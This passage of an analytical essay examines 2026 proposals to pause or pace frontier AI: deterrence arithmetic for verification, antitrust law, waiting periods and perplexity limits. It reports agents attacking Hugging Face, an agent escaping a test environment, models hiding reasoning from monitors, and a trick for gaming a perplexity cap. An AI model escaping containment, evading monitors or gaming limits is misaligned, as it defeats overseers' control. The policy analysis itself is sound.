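7(1 − *d*) < 4, so that *d* > 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

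Several weak methods could together reach this level. If three independent methods each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a cheater, the chance that at least one would do so is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3). In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a small facility is harder to find by satellite and also employs fewer potential whistleblowers.

The required chance of detection also depends on what happens to a cheater who is caught. The Internet Governance Project doubts that anyone could enforce a pause against a large and powerful state. If a cheater who is caught keeps a payoff of 2, the required chance rises to 60 per cent. If it keeps 4, even certain detection will not deter it. A larger lead also raises the required chance. If the lead that Favaro and Clark describe is worth 20 instead of 7, the chance has to exceed 80 per cent.

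The calculation leaves out other factors. A lab caught cheating late may already have a finished model, which inspectors can't be sure of taking back. False accusations also make honesty less worthwhile. If an honest lab has a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and left with a payoff of 0, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 43 to about 49 per cent. Deterrence also depends on how likely labs think detection is, so a secret method may deter nobody even if it works very well.

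Deterrence is also easier than reassurance. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If the checks would catch a cheater 43 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the probability of cheating falls only to

(0.2 × 0.57) / (0.2 × 0.57 + 0.8) ≈ 12 per cent.

With checks that catch 95 per cent of cheaters, it would fall to about 1 per cent. Checks that catch 43 per cent may deter a rational rival, but a lab that does not trust its rival's judgement will want much better ones before it stops. This is why Anthropic's condition that others stop "in a verifiable manner" requires more than a reasonable chance of catching cheaters.

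### What the Anthropic Institute has done since June

The Anthropic Institute said in June that it would publish the results of its planned conversations. Its research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May, lists four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI-driven research and development. Verification is not one of them. By early December the institute had apparently published neither these results nor a verification method of its own.

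In September, Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to examine its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). These evaluators might notice if Anthropic resumed training during a pause, but they could not tell it whether its competitors had stopped.

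## Who may order a pause and whether companies may agree to one

Good inspections would show whether the labs had stopped, but somebody would first have to decide that they should. That raises a question of standing, meaning who is entitled to decide on behalf of everyone a pause affects. Someone also needs the legal power to enforce the decision, and someone has to settle disputes about it. The 2023 letter, Anthropic's 2026 essay and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) give different answers:

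| Text | Who should decide | Who could stop the work | Who would judge disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Not "unelected tech leaders" | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly | Independent experts, who would audit shared safety protocols |
| 2026 essay | Labs in several countries, with wider deliberation | Each lab, for its own work | Left open |
| OpenAI's report | Democratic governments | Not specified; the federal evaluator could only advise | Not specified |

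### Who is entitled to decide

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its letter that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it also asked those leaders to decide on a pause. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a pause leaves the question open for others to decide, which may no longer be possible once a lab has built a dangerous system. Companies also often decide, without asking anyone, not to make something.

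A halt by a whole industry is closer to private regulation, though. It would delay useful products for people who had no say, and someone would have to decide when work could resume. The institute wanted independent experts to oversee the safety rules for resuming. Those experts would also be unelected, and the institute did not say in the letter who would appoint them.

Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's essay that a "wider deliberative process" was missing and that people outside AI companies should be involved. But the labs would still make the agreement, so outsiders could join the discussion without having a vote. Favaro and Clark don't say what should happen if the public wanted a pause and the labs did not.

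OpenAI's report, which came out a day before the essay, gives the clearest answer about who should decide, which is that democratic processes should set the pace of AI. Its detailed proposals are weaker than that principle. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the report, points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also notes that Anthropic proposed, eight days after the date on OpenAI's report, that government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail tests. Anthropic's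 proposal would have given an elected government more power over finished models than OpenAI's, although OpenAI made the stronger statement about democratic control.

Both proposals are mainly about releasing models, while a pause would stop their training. OpenAI also wants independent assessors to periodically measure progress towards recursive self-improvement inside companies. These assessments would help a government decide when to order a pause, but would not give it the power to do so.

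Anyone who thinks elected governments must set the pace of AI development must also accept that they may refuse to slow it. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September 2026. If the labs had stopped together anyway, they would have overruled an elected president on a matter that OpenAI says belongs to democratic governments. A pause that included Chinese labs would also need the agreement of China's government, which OpenAI's principle doesn't cover because China is not a democracy.

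### Who would judge disputes

The parties to a pause could disagree about whether the trigger had occurred, whether a party had cheated, or whether it was time to resume. Deciding when to resume is partly political, because it depends on how much risk people will accept. A technical body could report what a model can do, but governments could not determine from that report how much risk is acceptable.

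CAISI could do some of the technical work, but Chinese developers would be unlikely to accept an American agency as their judge. Sam Altman suggested a wider body in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would offer "expert and impartial analysis" and make AI available to countries and companies that followed its rules. Exclusion would be a real penalty for a country without frontier models, but would matter less to one that can build its own. American leadership would also make it hard to convince Beijing that the forum was impartial.

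At the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report what they find, and a separate board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. An AI agreement could copy this separation, though a board that included the suspected country's allies might never reach a decision.

### Why rivals may not agree to stop

Even if the labs found a judge they all trusted, American law might forbid their agreement. Felstead (2026) explains why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output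 are a standard example, because rivals that produce less can usually charge more or offer customers less for the same price. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition in its own field was too dangerous.

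Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the distinction is one of degree. But no bridge could threaten a whole society, and a judge might reasonably think this difference in scale matters.

### A private agreement for six months

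Suppose five frontier labs sign a contract not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. The contract proves an agreement between direct competitors. The labs could argue that they had restricted research, not output, since their existing models would stay on sale. But Felstead counts limits on development as output restrictions, and a model can't be sold until it has been trained. If the judge accepted Felstead's view, the labs would lose without a hearing on whether the pause made anyone safer.

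If the judge applied the rule of reason instead, the labs' best defense would be that the pause helps competition. For example, they might argue that shared tests written during the pause would help customers compare models. This would be a stronger legal argument than preventing a catastrophe, even though that would be the real reason for the pause.

Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose that 50 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and that the pause makes those subscriptions worth 5 per cent less than they would have been. The customers' loss over six months is

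50 million × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $300 million,

so the labs would owe $900 million. These numbers are invented, but the total is only about a week of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. Labs that thought they were preventing a disaster could afford to pay it. Their lawyers would probably worry more about years of litigation, about state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and about criminal charges, which the Justice Department can bring for the clearest violations.

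The contract might also be useless against cheating. American courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so if one lab secretly resumed training, the others could not count on a court to make that lab pay damages. They would lose one of the simplest ways to make cheating unprofitable.

The antitrust risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Antitrust law poses little problem if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. A court could find a formal agreement between labs illegal per se. Separate contracts between each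 lab and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output.

Labs can cooperate in other ways with less antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the Mercatus Center discusses, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It might cover labs that develop safety tests together, but an agreement not to do research is hard to present as joint research. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That may well be true of testing and sharing information, but it may not be true of a joint halt.

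### An order from the government

If Congress forbade the same training runs for the same six months, customers would still get no better products, but the labs would not be conspiring, because each would be obeying the law. Felstead calls such a statute the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. It would also settle the question of standing, and the courts could resolve disputes between the government and American labs.

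A government order would shield labs from antitrust liability only if it were binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint buying programme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Labs that paused together because a White House adviser had encouraged them could also lack immunity. Even under a binding order, labs would lose their protection if they privately agreed to pause for longer than the law required.

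An American law could not make a lab in China stop. The pause that Favaro and Clark describe would therefore need either orders from several governments or a treaty that each country wrote into its own law. The labs could hold technical talks in the meantime, but governments would have to make the pause binding.

### Separate promises made in public

In June 2026, Anthropic published a promise that depended on what its rivals did, and each of them could publish the same one. Anthropic signed no contract with them, and it is uncertain whether such promises would amount to an agreement.

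Section 1 does not prohibit companies from watching each other and adjusting their conduct. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described firms in a concentrated market that set high prices by recognising their shared interests, and said this was "not in itself unlawful". Companies can presumably respond to each other's pauses in the same way. But the Court held in *Interstate Circuit* (1939) that companies can conspire without speaking to each other if they accept an invitation to a common plan. In that case, a cinema chain sent several film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as recipients, and they went along with its demands.

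Anthropic's sentence resembles an invitation, because it states what the company expects to do if competitors do the same. It is vague, with no date, duration or limit for anyone to accept. There is no agreement if nobody answers, but a court could more easily infer an agreement if five labs published the same promise and stopped in the same week.

The essay's reasoning would help the plaintiffs. Courts look for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone, and Favaro and Clark wrote that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. If a lab has argued convincingly that stopping alone is pointless, its decision to stop alongside others looks more like part of a deal.

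Verification adds to the legal risk because labs would have to cooperate to inspect each other's data centres, which they don't have to do to read each other's announcements. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, including verification and penalties for cheating, also show that the companies have an agreement. Government inspectors would reduce this risk, since the labs could report to them instead of to each other.

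On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it that day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to "collective restraint" in place of individual responsibility.

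The plaintiffs' theory is plausible, but they would have to show that the four leaders committed their companies to a course of action, not just that they agreed with an essay. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by AI company employees as an early sign of coordination. According to MLex (2026), the statement had more than 1,200 signatures and called for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for action, even if the result would reduce competition, so the statement is weak evidence of a conspiracy. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the case.

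### The 2023 letter under the same law

The 2023 letter does not mention antitrust law. Publishing it created no antitrust problem because the Future of Life Institute doesn't sell AI models, and a lab that independently decided to stop after reading it would not have broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The companies could also have lawfully obeyed a government moratorium, which the letter proposed as a fallback.

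The Future of Life Institute hoped a joint commitment would relieve the competitive pressure on the labs, but an agreement to relieve that pressure would have come close to what antitrust law forbids. The letter also called on labs to write shared safety protocols, which would have been easier to defend because industries often set common standards.

Three researchers at Google's DeepMind were among the letter's prominent signatories. A plaintiff using the 2026 lawsuit's reasoning might have cited their names as evidence of coordination. Their signatures would have been weak evidence, because a researcher's signature does not commit an employer, and Google went on training Gemini.

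### What officials have said since June 2026

American officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Amodei's September essay suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history.

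The companies have not all asked for the same thing. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it began giving the public more confidence in its safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than permission to talk. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticized the request, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

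Official guidance is more realistic. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February, before Anthropic's essay, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on possible new guidance for collaborations between competitors. Felstead says several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. He wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption, and many favoured guidance. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected to any balancing of safety against competition, partly because of the engineers' case.

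Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He favours a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks that until one exists, Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause, even if the labs solve the verification problem. Guidance would only partly change that advice. If the Justice Department stated in a letter that it did not intend to challenge a pause, the labs would have less to fear from federal prosecutors, but a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could still sue.

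## Pausing compared with pacing

By the time subscribers sued over a joint slowdown in September 2026, the labs' leaders were talking more about pacing than about a pause. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it, for example through waiting periods or limits on capability.

Pausing for six months and working at half speed for a year both leave a lab six months behind where it would have been. During a pause, no stronger model appears, so researchers have time to study the existing ones. Under pacing, labs keep releasing new models and earning money from them, which makes pacing easier for companies to accept. Pacing is also harder to verify, because inspectors have to measure progress rather than confirm that certain training runs are not happening. METR's estimates for Anthropic had a wide margin of error even with inside access.

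### From the employees' letter to agreed limits

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In it, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Like Favaro and Clark in June, they wanted an option, in this case "to buy time", and they thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. But their statement does not use the word "pause", which may have made it easier to sign. Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic all signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the labs to start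 designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*), and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

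His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

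Amodei also argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but not about the safety rules that the letter also asked for.

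OpenAI was moving in the same direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes an essay in which Pachocki worried that monitoring was becoming less reliable. OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. It avoids training on that text so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He attributed the decline partly to models getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and being able to do more of it without writing it out.

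On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

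Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That is too harsh, because Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab that reached the threshold before it could show that people can still monitor its models would have to stop making them more capable until it could. That would be a pause with the trigger and release condition that the June essay lacked, although nobody has yet put a number on the trigger. Pacing and pausing are therefore less distinct than the labs' wording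 suggests.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he continued to think that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This seems to contradict Anthropic's June essay, which supported having the option to pause and promised that the company would join a verified slowdown or pause.

The word "infeasible" is easy to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal. The systems that would let labs verify a joint pause did not exist in either June or November, so by Anthropic's own standard nobody could yet carry out the kind of pause it had described. Someone can think a pause is infeasible today and still want to make it feasible.

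The word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the promise, which makes sense only if some pause would be worth having. Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A verified pause that included China would remove the first reason. The other two would remain, because a pause would still delay new cures, and the belief that AI can be built safely does not depend on what rivals do. Anyone who gave full weight to those two reasons would hardly want to pause, even in the situation Favaro and Clark described.

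The two texts still don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic could keep the June promise by slowing down. Amodei may also have meant only an immediate stop, or one without verification, though he didn't say so. But he wrote that he "continued" to hold this view, so he presumably held it in June as well. A rival that reads both texts should expect Anthropic to slow down alongside it, but be less confident that Anthropic would halt.

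In the same sentence, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on rivals, but its condition is very hard to meet. A company could believe that a safe method exists, doubt that it has found one, and still continue under the promise's wording. Hinton's 2023 condition instead put the burden of proof on the case for continuing.

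### Waiting periods

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for a fixed time, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. The company could continue its research with older models, and the proposal would not prevent it from selling the new one. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before the company uses it to build the next one.

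The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

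The calculation assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland rightly calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by dividing one large improvement into several small ones. Passing legislation by January 2027 would also be very quick.

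Anthropic began with a much shorter period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

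It may seem that the delays should add up to more. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. But researchers keep working during each wait, only with a weaker assistant. If the new model would make research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *L* days costs

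*L*(1 − 1/*g*) days of progress.

With *L* = 14 and *g* = 1.5, the lab loses a little under 5 days for each model, so 84 days of waiting over six generations delay it by only 28 days. The value of *g* is invented, and Lifland's model is far more detailed. A waiting period works best when each model is a huge improvement on the last, because *g* is then large and the lab loses nearly the whole wait.

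A waiting period is hard to enforce because the forbidden activity takes place inside the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help, because they could see which model the researchers were using. He called such access the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic's promise also covers only its own research, so a rival that has bought access to the new model could start using it sooner.

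### Blocking dangerous training and capping research

Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the training, internal use or commercial release of a frontier model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He asked for a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects judgements to be contested under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He still prefers this to trusting a company to weigh risks to the public against its own benefits.

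He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Unlike a limit on final training runs, such a cap would cover researchers' experiments. It would also stay effective as AI took over more of the work, because a company with millions of AI researchers would still need chips to run them and test their ideas.

Inspectors would find such a cap hard to verify with most methods available in 2026. Telling training from inference would not be enough, because an AI agent doing research for its own company and a chatbot answering a customer are both running inference. Inspectors would also need to know what the agent was working on.

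### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI wanted to express its capability limits partly in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and

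perplexity = e^loss.

If a model always gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid labs from going below some value.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's version of the idea, in which each lab could adopt common limits and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Because each lab would act on its own, this might carry less antitrust risk than a contract.

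Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it also reflects gains from better training methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee makes a similar point, that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop when it reaches the limit.

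Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also objected that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants.

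*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the first objection with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would not restrict. Kaplan worried that labs would rely more heavily on reinforcement learning even though it creates its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the time at the limit to look for better ways to train.

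In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity grew 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If this holds for the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the speed of progress, so an improvement that would have taken a year would take about 1.9 years (1 / 0.52). Ivanov is not sure the result holds for those labs, and under a real limit they would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover.

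The AI Futures Project looked at a simple version of the proposal, in which labs train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a lab could cheat. It could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give any word with a Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would have to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden.

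They also worry about what they call an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. If researchers keep finding better methods, a company that breaks the limit, or sees it relaxed, could catch up very quickly. Hassabis made the same objection to a ten-year moratorium. Nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem:

| Instrument | What it restricts | What continues | What builds up unused |
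|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a much stronger new model for AI research | Research with older models | The new model's abilities |
| Cap on research compute | Computing power for work on stronger models | Serving customers and other uses | Chips that the company could switch back to research |
| Perplexity limit | Training base models that predict text better than the limit allows | Reinforcement learning and research on methods | Better training methods |
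| Pause on large runs, as in the 2023 letter | Training models above a fixed level | Smaller runs and most research | Chips and better methods |

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, though they think other measures would work better. An overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the burst of progress when it ends outweighs the time gained, and governments or labs could lift the limit gradually. They are more concerned that today's base models may already be good enough. If so, reinforcement learning alone might turn them into systems that fully automate AI research, and those systems could build stronger ones despite the limit.

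### Steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took alone

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

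In Lifland's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because Lifland was estimating when the whole field reaches a danger point, while Amodei was talking about a company's position in a race, where losing six weeks to a competitor can matter a lot.

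OpenAI had gone further in one respect. It says that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused both the training and the testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". So two leading labs stopped some of their work while rivals were free to continue. This is hard to reconcile with Dans's assumption that each actor always does better by continuing, unless the pauses set the companies back less than they suggest.

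In June, Anthropic argued that one lab's pause would accomplish much less than a joint one. Its two later steps don't refute this, since neither slowed the race by much. But they show that a lab that stops to protect its weights or improve its training makes its own next model safer, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's June argument left out this benefit. If Anthropic can stop for six weeks to do this, it can't rule out a longer stop simply because it would be alone.

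Amodei weakened the argument further in a footnote to his November essay. He has long wanted a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices pressure others to copy them. He wrote there that this still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic would therefore keep some of its influence if it lost first place by pausing.

The six-week delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than the June promise, but much weaker evidence than several months without training would be. The 14-day trial is a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay was, although Lifland sees some value in practising the technique.

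### Those who want more and those who want less

Häggström thought all this hopelessly inadequate. In September he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down to 50. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop the car, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85.

Lifland also wants to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, before negotiating an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind. In July the employees had asked for tools to be ready before anyone needed them, whereas Lifland would use the pause itself to help bring about the agreement.

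Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks an additional year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, and the American lead over China might provide at least part of that time. Lifland thinks researchers need many years, more than any American lead would provide, so a US slowdown cannot replace an agreement with China. Nobody can currently settle this by measurement. An error by Amodei would be worse, because the world may lose control of AI, while an error by Lifland would make it wait longer than necessary for AI's benefits.

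Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposals. He argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and he considers even those practices woefully inadequate.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped the rules to benefit itself, often at the expense of newcomers. Parts of the plan could have this effect, because compulsory audits and giving evaluators the same access as employees would be a much heavier burden for a young company that had just reached the frontier than for Anthropic. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that make it harder for Chinese rivals to buy chips.

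Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A waiting period would set the leading company back most, because a company further behind may have no model that advances the frontier. Amodei opposed a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wrote that complying with the new rules should not protect AI companies from being sued. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would have taken the opposite position on both.
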